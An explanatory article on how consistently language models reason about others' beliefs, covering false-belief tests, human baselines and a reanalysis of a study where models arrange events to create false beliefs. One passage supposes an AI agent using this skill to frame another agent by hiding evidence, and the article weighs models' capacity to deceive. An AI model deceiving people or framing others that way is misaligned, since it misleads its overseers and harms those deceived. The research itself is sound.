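# How consistently frontier language models reason about other people across contexts, compared with humans

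## What social-reasoning tests measure and what it means to be robust

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, and to use it to predict or influence what they do. Psychologists have long tested it in children. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have adapted the same tests for artificial systems. They now give them mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some of these models now match or beat adults on these tests, but it is harder to measure whether they succeed as consistently as adults do. For example, a model might solve a problem that takes place in a hotel but fail the same problem when it is moved to a hospital. Robustness is how little performance changes when features that should not affect difficulty change.

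### The Sally-Anne story and beliefs about beliefs

The best-known test dates from 1985, when Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith adapted an earlier experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

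The right answer is the basket. A child who says "the box" is reporting where the marble is, which Sally has no way of knowing. This is a false-belief task, which asks what someone will think or do when their belief no longer matches the facts. The mismatch matters because, if Sally had stayed and watched, a child could answer correctly without considering what she believed. Experimenters add two control questions, asking where the marble really is and where it was at the start. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) explains that these check that the child followed the story and did not choose the basket by luck. Children usually pass the task by the age of four or five. In the 1985 experiment, 23 of the 27 children without a diagnosis passed.

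Beliefs can also be about other beliefs, and the order of a belief is the number of beliefs nested in it. "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" is first order, and "Anne believes that Sally believes it" is second order. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, a computational study, includes a story that extends a first-order problem to a second-order one. The story begins like the Sally-Anne test, with Ayla moving some chocolate from a drawer to a toy box while Murat is out of the room. Murat then passes the window and sees her do it, but Ayla does not notice him. If a child is asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look, the correct answer is the drawer, because Ayla does not know that he saw her. "The toy box" is wrong, but it would be the right answer to two easier questions, where the chocolate is and where Murat will look, so the error alone does not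 show whether a child ignored both characters' beliefs or only Ayla's.

### From a children's test to a test for machines

Stories this regular are easy to produce by the thousand. Nematzadeh and colleagues wrote a small grammar that generates them, with people, rooms, objects and containers as interchangeable parts. In each story, Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry. The stories differ in what Sally sees and what Anne knows about it. The researchers assumed that anyone who enters a room sees where things are, so in the last column below, Sally learns where the milk is when she returns, after Anne has left.

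| Question | Sally sees the move | Sally is away during the move | Sally is away, then returns after Anne leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think Sally searches for it? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

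The neural networks of 2018 all failed. One usually answered the second-order question correctly, but when Sally had been away, it was right only about half the time on the simpler question of where she will look. People find the second-order question harder. The researchers suspected that the pattern of correct answers caused this reversal. The last two columns describe very similar stories, but "Where will Sally look?" has a different answer in each, while the answer to the second-order question is "fridge" in both. When the researchers incorrectly relabelled the data so that the answers about Sally matched too, the network learned them. It had apparently never needed to track anyone's belief to get the harder question right. Adding random sentences to the stories also lowered accuracy.

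Large language models did far better, but the published stories might have been in their training data. To avoid this problem, Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Newer models have done much better. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several coloured containers. GPT-5 gave almost 100% to the container that matched the character's belief and 0% to the one that actually held the object. The older, smaller GPT-4o-mini gave the right container between 12% and 35% and spread the rest across the others.

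Success on these stories gradually came to mean "having" a theory of mind. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) think much of the dispute over machines comes from different uses of this phrase. Some researchers mean that a model gives the same answers as people, which is all a score measures, while others mean that it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation.

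### What a human baseline is

A human baseline is the set of scores that a particular group of people achieved on the same items the models answered. "Human level" always means that group's level, which can change with the people tested, the testing conditions and the scoring method.

The human comparison group differs between studies. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared eleven models with children aged seven to ten. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, recruited forty adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and admitted only those who first passed two simple tasks of the same type. They therefore describe their baseline as Prolific participants who succeeded on a basic task, a narrower group than "humans". Because such details matter,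 *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, and how they were recruited.

The human score on a test also depends on how researchers calculate it. The survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) reports that some researchers average individual scores, some score the majority answer to each item, and some test experts to get a ceiling. The first two methods can give very different results. If 60 out of 100 people answer each question correctly, the average score is 60%, but the majority answer is always right, so the majority score is 100%.

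### A human-level result: GPT-4 on nested beliefs

One of the most cited claims of human-level performance relies on majority scoring. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026, *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience*) compared five models with British adults. The models are old by now, since the researchers queried them between February 2023 and January 2024, but the human sample is still unusually large.

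The researchers wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each involving three to five characters, on subjects such as workplace rivalry, infidelity and a surprise. Each story came with twenty statements to judge true or false. Ten were about what characters think or feel about one another, at increasing depth. The other ten were statements of similar length about plain facts in the story, included to check comprehension and memory. The researchers counted the reader's own thought as the first order, so their orders 2 to 6 are called first to fifth order here.

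The researchers collected 29,259 responses from people aged 18 to 65 with English as a first language. Each person read one story and judged one statement, so that nobody could improve with practice. An earlier version of the study, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), describes a pilot with 1,440 people in which 17 statements gave participants trouble. The researchers found 15 of these ambiguous and reworded them. They also argued for comparing the models with adults rather than children, because adults will mostly be the ones talking to them.

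Each model's answer was determined by the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. It counted as "true" if "True", "true" and "TRUE" together made up more than 50% of the total probability for all spellings of "true" and "false". The human answer to each statement was the majority response. There were 70 statements about minds, each presented in four slightly different ways, which gave 280 answers for each model and for the human majority. GPT-4 got 248 right (88.6%) and the human majority got 253 (90.4%), a difference well within chance. Google's Flan-PaLM got 236 (84.3%), significantly fewer than the human majority.

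| Order of belief | Order in the study's own count | Human majority | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 3 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Third | 4 | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| Fourth | 5 | 98% | 82% | 77% |
| Fifth | 6 | 82% | 93% | 71% |

On the deepest statements, GPT-4 had 52 of 56 answers right against 46 for people, but the study's own test found no significant difference. The 56 answers also come from only 14 distinct statements. This is weak support for the abstract's claim that GPT-4 exceeded adults at this level. The only significant difference between GPT-4 and people at any single depth was at fourth order, where people did better. These results suggest that GPT-4 roughly equalled the majority verdict of British adults on this set of stories. That does not mean it equalled a typical adult, who may well do worse than the majority.

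The study includes one small test of consistency. Half the time the question read "true or false?" and half the time "false or true?", which should make no difference. PaLM, the model from which Google built Flan-PaLM, answered "true" to 73% of statements with one wording and 47% with the other. GPT-3.5 went from 44% to 23%. GPT-4 stayed at 47.5%, and people's answers barely changed. But each person judged only one statement, so the human data can't show how much an individual varies from story to story. Street and colleagues write that consistent performance across different formulations and kinds of task should increase confidence in an underlying ability.

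### Three kinds of change

What "holding up" requires depends on what a tester changes, and the milk story is enough to show how.

One way to test robustness is to change a problem's setting but keep its structure. The kitchen could become a hospital ward, the milk a clipboard, and Sally and Anne two nurses, with everyone seeing and missing the same events as before. A consistent reasoner should give the corresponding answer and, over many such problems, succeed about equally often in every setting. To test this, Slater and colleagues wrote 120 goals with placeholders such as "Person 1" and "Room 1", then filled in each one five times, for a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. But expectations about who knows what in a hospital, for example, might make a problem easier or harder for anyone. Testing people on the same items helps account for this,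 because a setting that is harder for everyone should lower both human and model scores.

**A small edit that should reverse the answer.** Let Sally stay in the kitchen while Anne moves the milk. The story has hardly changed, but Sally will now look in the pantry. Keller and Eisenmann describe a similar edit to another classic task, in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, the person expects chocolate; if it is transparent, they can see the popcorn. Here a consistent reasoner has to change its answer, and one that repeats the old answer has failed, however stable its output looks. (Other edits, such as a new colour for the fridge, should leave the answer alone, and the standard for those is the same as for a new setting.)

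A tester can keep the events of a scene fixed and change the question. *Think Twice* (2023) distinguishes questions about what Sally believes, what she will do when she comes back, and what Anne thinks Sally thinks. *ToMChallenges* (2023) presents the same content as multiple choice, as true-or-false statements, and as true-or-false statements with an instruction to reason step by step. The answers may differ, but they have to fit one account of who believes what. If Sally wants the milk and believes it is in the fridge, she will go to the fridge, so a subject that gets her belief right but her action wrong has not used the belief to predict the action.

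Separate scores for the belief and action questions may not show how often a subject gets both right for the same scene. A subject that answers 80% of each correctly may have both right in as many as 80% of the scenes or as few as 60%, depending on whether its errors fall on the same scenes. A lower score on second-order questions doesn't prove inconsistency, since children find them harder than first-order ones, but a drop caused by changing "true or false" to "false or true" is hard to justify.

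### Why an average is not enough

In this example, two subjects solve false-belief problems in five settings. Their scores are invented, and each is based on so many problems that luck has no effect.

| Setting | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 80% | 100% |
| School | 80% | 90% |
| Airport | 80% | 80% |
| Farm | 80% | 70% |
| Hospital | 80% | 60% |
| **Average** | **80%** | **80%** |

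A and B tie on a leaderboard, but A is by far the better choice for work in a hospital, and B is the better choice for a hotel. In an untested setting, A's record suggests a score of about 80%, while B's gives little idea what to expect.

A model's average score and its consistency are separate measures, and high consistency does not show ability. In the study by Street and colleagues, Google's LaMDA answered "true" to every statement. Since half the statements at every depth were true, it scored 50% at each depth under every wording, which is consistent but shows no grasp of the stories. A model can also score well on average but inconsistently. Slater and colleagues report that GPT-5 outperformed people at arranging what characters believe but was less robust than they were across the five settings.

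## An experiment in which GPT-5 outperformed people at arranging beliefs

In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches Sally acquire a false belief and then answers a question about it. In a June 2026 version by Slater and colleagues, the player is inside the scene and has to make Sally believe the marble is in the basket when it is really in the box. The player decides when she should leave the room and what to move while she is away.

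The player can't talk to Sally or anyone else. Slater and colleagues are testing what they call non-conversational planning theory of mind, the ability to plan a series of actions that leaves other people with particular beliefs, without persuading them through conversation. They chose it because companies increasingly use language models as agents, which act through software tools as well as answering questions. An assistant might bring up live flight data so that its user correctly expects a friend's plane to be late. But an agent that had done something wrong might use the same skill to frame another agent by leaving some evidence in plain view and hiding the rest.

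### The story generator underneath

The scenes run on ExploreToM, a program that Sclar, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (2024) to write false-belief stories automatically. It records where everything is, what each character believes about that, and what each character thinks every other character believes. Each action in a story has a rule for updating these records. When Beth leaves the kitchen, the program records that she has gone, that everyone in the kitchen knows it, and that each of them believes the others know. Anyone outside the kitchen still believes that Beth is there.

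With these records, the program can generate questions such as "Where does Charles think that Anne will search for the apple?" and look up the answers, so no language model or human marker has to judge them. When Sclar and colleagues had 100 such questions about 12 stories answered by hand, 99 of the answers matched the program's. The rules therefore seem close to what people assume about who knows what.

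ExploreToM can also search for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It builds a story a few actions at a time, tests the model on each partial story, and prioritizes those with the lowest accuracy, with a small adjustment for how likely each one is to meet the user's requirements, such as the number of characters. In December 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9% on the hardest of 18 categories of story produced this way and 77% on the easiest. The program selected these stories because GPT-4o failed them, so the 9% doesn't show how the model does on ordinary stories, though it is often cited as evidence of how badly models reason about beliefs. The result is also old, and *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that small models improved on ExploreToM after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers.

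Many of GPT-4o's mistakes came from losing track of where things were, rather than what characters believed. It answered 58% of questions correctly when the answer depended on which character the question was about, but only 37% when the answer was the same for every character. Any task of this kind requires keeping track of both locations and beliefs.

Slater and colleagues kept the record-keeping but dropped the search for hard stories. They also dropped an optional step in which a language model rewrites the list of events as natural prose, because it had made the stories easier. Their biggest change was to specify the beliefs and have the player choose events that would produce them. This guarantees that false beliefs come up, which generating events at random does not. Sclar and colleagues found that in 87% of randomly generated stories with two people and two moves of an object, no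 question about beliefs had an answer that depended on which character it was about.

### Solving a goal step by step

The player has six actions.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Enter a room | Puts a character, or the player, in that room |
| Leave a room | Takes them to a place where they see nothing |
| Move an object to a room | Changes which room the object is in |
| Put an object in a container | For example, puts a laptop in a drawer |
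| Take an object out of a container | Reverses the previous action |
| Change an object's state | For example, sets a laptop's charge to 50% |

The characters go wherever the player sends them and otherwise only watch. They see everything that happens in their room and nothing elsewhere. When they return to a room, they see it as it is now, except for the insides of containers, which are opaque. The player has to be in the same room as an object to move it.

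The instructions for human participants include an example with three requirements. Olivia must believe that the laptop is in the break room, Olivia must be in the cafeteria, and the laptop must be in reception. Everyone and everything starts in the same room.

| Step | Where the laptop is | Where Olivia is | Where Olivia believes the laptop is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | starting room | starting room | starting room |
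| 1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room | break room | break room | break room |
| 2. Move Olivia to the cafeteria | break room | cafeteria | break room |
| 3. Move the laptop to reception | reception | cafeteria | break room |

The attempt would fail if the player did step 3 before step 2, because Olivia would see the laptop being moved and her belief would be correct. It would also fail if she passed through reception at the end. The player must remember to enter the break room too, or step 3 is impossible.

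Goals that involve beliefs about beliefs take more care. One of the examples from Slater and colleagues, with names filled in, requires all of this to be true at once:

- Liam believes Ava is in the break room.
- Ava is in the break room.
- Ava believes that Liam believes the laptop is in the break room.
- Liam believes the laptop is in the lobby.
- The laptop is in the break room.

Suppose everyone starts in the break room with the laptop. Then every statement is already true except the one about the lobby, and the player only has to give Liam a single false belief. The difficulty is doing so without spoiling the rest. Seven moves are enough:

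1. Send Liam to the lobby.
2. Take Ava out to where she sees nothing.
3. Move the laptop to the lobby, where Liam sees it arrive.
4. Follow it to the lobby.
5. Take Liam out to where he sees nothing.
6. Move the laptop back to the break room.
7. Send Ava back to the break room.

Liam has to leave before Ava does, because otherwise he would see her leave and stop believing that she is in the break room. Ava doesn't see any of the laptop's moves, so she still thinks Liam believes it is where they last saw it together.

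### From 24 goals to 600 tasks

Slater and colleagues built all their goals from 24 base goals, each combining one of four subjects with one of six forms of belief. The subject is the room a person is in, the room an object is in, the container an object is in, or the state of an object, such as the temperature of a minibar. Two of the forms are first-order beliefs, which can be true or false. The other four are second-order beliefs, which can be right or wrong about a belief that is itself true or false. The researchers call the eight base goals with no false belief at any level true-belief goals, and the other 16 false-belief goals.

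The size of a goal is the number of base goals in it. The example with Liam and Ava has size 2, and the laptop example with Olivia has size 1. The researchers used 120 goals: all 24 of size 1, 64 of size 2 and 32 of size 3. Each goal appears in all five settings, from the government building to the wedding reception, which makes 600 tasks. Of these, 160 involve only true beliefs and 440 involve at least one false belief. The rooms, objects and containers differ between settings, but the characters' names come from the same list. To pass, a player has to satisfy every statement in the goal at the same time.

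### How people took the test

Prolific, which employs one of the researchers, supplied the forty participants. All were fluent in English and had a record of finishing earlier studies. They earned about £9 an hour for a session of roughly 50 minutes. They had up to five attempts at each of two screening tasks, with feedback after every attempt. In one, the goal was for Olivia to believe that a laptop was in a desk drawer when it was in a filing cabinet. Anyone who failed all five attempts at either task left the study early with a smaller payment. Two later tasks checked attention with a trivial instruction, such as moving Olivia to the break room, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed both.

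Each participant then tried 15 tasks, 4 with only true beliefs and 11 with false ones. Together, the 40 participants covered 600 tasks, with one attempt at each. The human pass rate is therefore an average over many people, but the result on any single task comes from one person's attempt and could be affected by a slip of the mouse.

People and models saw the tasks in different forms. In a pilot, people did unexpectedly badly on a text version that was as close as possible to the models' version. The researchers suspected the unfamiliar interface was the cause, so they built a display in which participants dragged pictures of people and objects between rooms and could read a log of their actions. The models kept the text version and could write up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning at each step.

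This change makes the task easier for people, which is reasonable because the experiment was meant to measure how well they plan for beliefs, not how well they read lists of commands. But the human score still depends heavily on the interface, so the finding that GPT-5 did better is more trustworthy than the size of its lead. The lead would presumably have been larger with the text version, and might have been smaller with a better display or an hour's practice.

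### What people and models achieved

GPT-5 completed 350 of the 440 false-belief tasks and people completed 241. Slater and colleagues show most of their pass rates only on charts, so the exact figures below are calculated from the counts, differences and variances they report.

| Subject | False-belief tasks passed | True-belief tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| People | 54.8% | 89.4% |
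| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 85.6% |

People outscored GPT-5 by 25 points on false-belief tasks, a gap far too large to be luck. They also clearly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only seven points, which could easily be chance.

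People passed 143 of the 160 true-belief tasks and GPT-5 passed 140. GPT-5's advantage comes entirely from the tasks in which somebody has to end up mistaken. On those tasks, the human pass rate was 35 points lower than on true-belief tasks, while GPT-5's was only 8 points lower.

The two Haiku models, small ones from 2024, show that a high score on true-belief tasks can mean little. They did about as well as people on these tasks, but together they succeeded at a false-belief task only once in 880 attempts. (The screening used for human participants would probably have removed both.) Slater and colleagues point out that a true-belief goal still requires some theory of mind, because the player has to make sure that the characters witness the right events. That is fair, but a player who does everything in front of everyone will often succeed. To create a false belief, the player has to work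 out what to hide and from whom, so the researchers concentrate on false-belief tasks.

Slater and colleagues describe the general difficulty of false-belief tasks as a positive sign for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because models may be better at informing people than at deceiving them. In a summary on Prolific's website, they call it "a modest piece of reassurance". The reassurance is weaker for GPT-5, as they acknowledge in the study, because it had the smallest gap between true-belief and false-belief tasks of any subject. The tasks also didn't test whether a model would choose to deceive anyone, since the researchers told every model which beliefs to produce.

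The two groups of tasks also differ in how often they involve second-order beliefs, which feature in three-quarters of the false-belief base goals and half of the true-belief ones. This probably explains little of the gap, because first-order and second-order statements in the false-belief tasks were about equally hard for people and the newer models.

Larger goals were harder for both people and models. In an analysis that pooled false-belief tasks with a question-and-answer version, each additional base goal multiplied Sonnet 4.5's odds of passing by about 0.41. At that rate, a subject that passes 80% of size 1 tasks (odds of 4 to 1) would pass about 62% at size 2 and 40% at size 3. GPT-5 passed between 60% and 70% of size 3 tasks. Its pass rate kept falling, though more slowly, on extra tasks of sizes 4 and 5.

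Slater and colleagues suggest that bigger goals put more strain on people's working memory and require models to find relevant details in a longer text. But even without these difficulties, scores would fall as goals got bigger, because a player must achieve every base goal to pass. A player with a fixed 80% chance of achieving each base goal would pass 64% of size 2 tasks and 51% of size 3 tasks.

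The version of GPT-5 tested is from August 2025, and the newest of the six models, Sonnet 4.5, is from the end of that September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the tasks on them. A rerun would be easy, since the code is public and the original runs took a few hours on a mid-range laptop. Until then, 79.5% is best read as what a leading model could do in the summer of 2025.

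### Acting compared with answering

Most researchers expect acting on knowledge to be harder for a model than answering questions about it. To test this, Slater and colleagues made a question-and-answer version of every task, which they gave only to models, not to people. They generated a story in which the goal comes true and asked the model one question for each statement in the goal. For Olivia and the laptop, they would ask where the laptop is, where Olivia is and where she believes the laptop is. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly.

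The table shows how the four stronger models did on the 440 false-belief tasks and their matching questions.

| Model | Passed both | Passed only the questions | Passed only by acting | Failed both | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 | 84.1% |

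Three of these models did much better at answering than at acting, as expected, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. The two rankings are exactly reversed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering and the worst at acting, and GPT-5 was the opposite. Sonnet and Opus differ by only one item on the questions, so their order there isn't meaningful. Still, someone choosing among these models by their answers would have had no reason to expect GPT-5 to be so far ahead at acting.

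GPT-5 failed the questions for 102 items, yet it completed 74 of the same tasks by acting. If acting required everything that answering does and more, this should almost never happen. Slater and colleagues measure how well failure at answering predicts failure at acting with a quantity they call normalised failure lift:

(P(fail acting given fail answering) − P(fail acting)) / (1 − P(fail acting))

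The numerator is how much the chance of failing a task rises when the model has failed the questions. The denominator is the largest possible rise. A value of 0 means that failing the questions doesn't change the chance of failing the task, and a value of 1 means that a model that fails the questions always fails the task.

GPT-5 failed 90 of 440 tasks, or 20.5%, and 28 of the 102 where it had failed the questions, or 27.5%. That is a rise of 7.0 points out of a possible 79.5, or 0.088. Sonnet 4.5 failed 231 of 440 tasks, or 52.5%, and 59 of the 85 where it had failed the questions, or 69.4%. That is a rise of 16.9 points out of a possible 47.5, or 0.356. The same ratio was 0.320 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.149 for Opus 4.1.

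Slater and colleagues' conclusion that the predictive link is broken for GPT-5 seems too strong. GPT-5 failed 27% of the tasks whose questions it had got wrong and 18% of those whose questions it had got right, so its answers still had some predictive value. The contrast with the other models also depends on the measure. GPT-5's odds of failing a task were about 1.7 times as high when it had failed the questions, compared with 2.4 times for Sonnet 4.5, 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Opus 4.1, which puts GPT-5 in the middle of the group. It differs from the others mainly in that its overall performance did not drop when it had to act.

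The reason for this is unclear. Slater and colleagues rule out a ceiling effect, in which scores bunch together because the test is too easy, since GPT-5 still failed about a fifth of the tasks. They suggest that because developers increasingly train models to work as agents, such models may handle a problem better when they have to act on it. Acting may also be easier because a player can choose a simple route to the goal, whereas a reader has to follow whatever events the story contains. That would help explain GPT-5's 74 successes, but not why acting was so much harder for the other models.

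### The claim about robustness

Slater and colleagues also compared pass rates across the five settings. The rates of GPT-5 and the other stronger models varied more than people's, both on false-belief tasks and on all tasks together, which is why the researchers call GPT-5 less robust. Only the Haiku models' rates varied less than people's on false-belief tasks, because those models failed nearly all of them in every setting. The researchers think the difference may mean that a model's success does not come from one general ability, as it appears to in people, and may rest more on associations between words. If so, a model could solve a problem set in a hotel partly because of how texts usually describe hotels, and lose that help when the same problem is set at a wedding.

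## Testing whether the difference in consistency exceeds chance

Slater and colleagues tested most of the differences they report for significance, but not the difference in consistency between GPT-5 and people. A test is needed because even a perfectly consistent subject's scores would vary across settings when each score comes from a limited number of tasks. GPT-5's scores on false-belief tasks varied about as much as would be expected from chance alone.

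### From variances to percentage points

The study measures consistency by the variance across contexts, which is the spread of a subject's pass rates over the settings. The variance is the sum of the squared differences between each setting's pass rate and the average, divided by one less than the number of settings. Subject B in the invented example earlier scored 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. The squared differences add up to 1,000, and dividing by 4 gives 250, or 0.025 with pass rates written as fractions. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is easier to read because it is in percentage points. For Subject B it is 15.8 points.

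| Tasks | People: variance | People: standard deviation | GPT-5: variance | GPT-5: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief | 0.0005 | 2.2 points | 0.0017 | 4.1 points |
| True-belief | 0.0018 | 4.2 points | 0.0098 | 9.9 points |
| All | 0.0001 | 1.0 point | 0.0022 | 4.7 points |

Comparing variances makes differences in spread look larger than they are. GPT-5's variance on all tasks is 22 times that of people, but its standard deviation is less than five times as large.

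Slater and colleagues also report a different set of variances, which are easy to confuse with these. They found that subjects' variances on false-belief tasks differed significantly, at 0.2483 for people and 0.1631 for GPT-5. Those figures are calculated from individual passes and failures, so they depend almost entirely on the pass rate. A subject that passes about half its tasks has a variance near 0.25, however consistent it is from one setting to another.

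### The spread that luck produces

Imagine a player with exactly an 80% chance of passing any task in any setting. Over 88 tasks, the number of false-belief tasks in each setting, this player will pass about 70 on average, but might pass 66 in the hotel and 75 in the hospital. The variance that this kind of luck produces is the chance variance:

chance variance = p × (1 − p) / n

Here p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks in each setting. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the square root of the chance variance, the standard error, beside every score. For the imaginary player, the chance variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 88, or 0.0018, so the standard error is 4.3 percentage points. The player's best and worst settings will typically be about ten points apart, even though the setting makes no difference.

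Slater and colleagues do not calculate chance variances. The figures below come from applying the formula to their pass counts. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a variance at least as large as the one observed.

| Tasks | Subject | Tasks per setting | Observed variance | Chance variance | How often luck gives this much or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief | People | 88 | 0.0005 | 0.0028 | 95% |
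| False-belief | GPT-5 | 88 | 0.0017 | 0.0018 | 45% |
| True-belief | People | 32 | 0.0018 | 0.0030 | 66% |
| True-belief | GPT-5 | 32 | 0.0098 | 0.0034 | 2% |
| All | People | 120 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 | 99% |
| All | GPT-5 | 120 | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 13% |

On false-belief tasks, which the researchers treat as the main test, GPT-5's variance is slightly below the variance expected by chance. Of the other three strong models, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are almost exactly at their chance variances, and Sonnet 4.5 is below its own.

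Oddly, people's scores varied much less than chance alone should produce, especially when all tasks are combined. Even a player whose ability never changed would show some chance variation, so at least part of people's consistency is probably luck. This also weakens the case, which the study's table seems to support, that people must be more consistent because their scores varied less than those of all four strong models. All four comparisons use the same human figure, so if it is low by luck, they are all wrong for the same reason.

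GPT-5's true-belief result is the best evidence that settings affect it, because chance alone would produce a variance this large only 2% of the time. However, this is one of ten results, since people and the four strong models each did two kinds of task, and chance would produce at least one result this unusual among ten about a fifth of the time.

### Why the formula gives an upper limit

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and that each has the same chance of being solved. In this experiment, the same 88 false-belief goals recur in all five settings. If a player always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 18, its pass rate is about 80% in every setting. The variance due to chance is then zero, but the formula gives 0.0018.

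Most players are somewhere in between. If goals differ in difficulty, the chance variance becomes

(p × (1 − p) − v) / n

where v is the variance of the pass probabilities from goal to goal. A player with a 95% chance on half the goals and a 65% chance on the rest still averages 80%, but its chance variance is 14% lower than the simple formula gives. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits, and a real effect of setting could be hiding beneath them.

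For GPT-5's false-belief variance to be significant at the 5% level, differences between goals would have to account for about 60% of the variation in its results. A share that large is possible. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), a small mathematics model solved many versions of the same school problems, and the choice of problem explained about three-quarters of the variation. If the share were as high for GPT-5, the variance expected by chance would be only about 0.0005, and the observed 0.0017 would be clear evidence of an effect.

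Two findings cast some doubt on whether the goals differed much in difficulty for GPT-5. If they did, GPT-5 should tend to fail both the task and the matching questions for the harder goals, but the correlation between its two results was only about 0.1. Goal size, the most obvious source of difficulty, also seems to explain only a small part of the variation. Neither finding is decisive, because answering questions is different from acting and goals may differ in ways other than size. A table of variances can't settle the matter, but the pass or fail result for every goal in every setting would.

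### Comparing GPT-5 with people directly

The F ratio is the usual test of whether two variances, here GPT-5's and people's, differ by more than chance. As StatsDirect's *F (Variance Ratio) Test* explains, the test divides the larger variance by the smaller, finds the probability of a ratio at least that large if the true variances were equal, and doubles that probability because either variance could have been the larger. Each subject has only 4 degrees of freedom here, one less than the number of settings, so the ratio must exceed 9.6 to be significant at the 5% level.

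| Tasks | F ratio | Probability if the true variances are equal |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief | 3.4 | 26% |
| True-belief | 5.4 | 13% |
| All | 22 | 1% |

The false-belief ratio is far from significant, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 is as robust as people. The data are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.35 to 33, so GPT-5 could be a good deal steadier than people or far less steady.

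The ratio for all tasks is significant but imprecise. The study rounds people's variance to 0.0001, so the real figure could be anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.00015, and the ratio anywhere from 14 to 45. Even 14 is above the significance threshold, so rounding alone can't explain the result.

The more serious problem is that people's variance seems to have been so small by coincidence. The score for all tasks in a setting is a weighted average of 32 true-belief tasks and 88 false-belief tasks. People's standard deviations across settings were 4.2 points on the first group and 2.2 on the second. If their scores on the two groups had varied independently, the standard deviation for all tasks would have been about 2.0 points. It was only 1.0, so the settings where people did better on true-belief tasks must mostly have been the ones where they did worse on false-belief tasks. There is no obvious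 reason why a setting such as a hotel should help people with one group and hinder them with the other. GPT-5's scores on the two groups happened to rise and fall together slightly, which raised its standard deviation for all tasks from about 4.0 points to 4.7. Without these two coincidences, the F ratio would have been about 4, well short of the threshold.

The comparison for all tasks gives some reason to suspect that GPT-5 is more sensitive to its setting than humans are, mainly because of the true-belief tasks. But it only weakly supports the general claim that GPT-5 is "less robust than humans across contexts". Slater and colleagues repeat that claim in their summary for Prolific, again without a test.

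### What the regression adds

Slater and colleagues cite a logistic regression as partial confirmation. This statistical model estimates how several factors change the odds of passing. It covers 7,200 results, from six language models on both versions of the 600 tasks, which is enough data to detect effects too small to see in any one model's scores.

The regression compares the odds of passing in each setting with the odds in the government building. The hotel's odds ratio is 1.291. If a model passes 80% of tasks in the government building, its odds there are 4 to 1. In the hotel, its odds would be 4 × 1.291, or 5.16 to 1, which is a pass rate of 83.8%.

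| Setting | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Pass rate from an 80% base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government building | 1 (reference) | | 80.0% |
| Hospital | 1.032 | 0.843 to 1.264 | 80.5% |
| Hotel | 1.291 | 1.052 to 1.584 | 83.8% |
| Military base | 1.182 | 0.964 to 1.449 | 82.5% |
| Wedding reception | 0.729 | 0.597 to 0.890 | 74.5% |

Only the hotel and the wedding differ significantly from the government building. Making four comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, but both differences remain significant after Holm's correction, one of the methods in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models. The setting therefore seems to affect these models as a group. The gap of about nine points between the hotel and the wedding is large enough to matter in practice.

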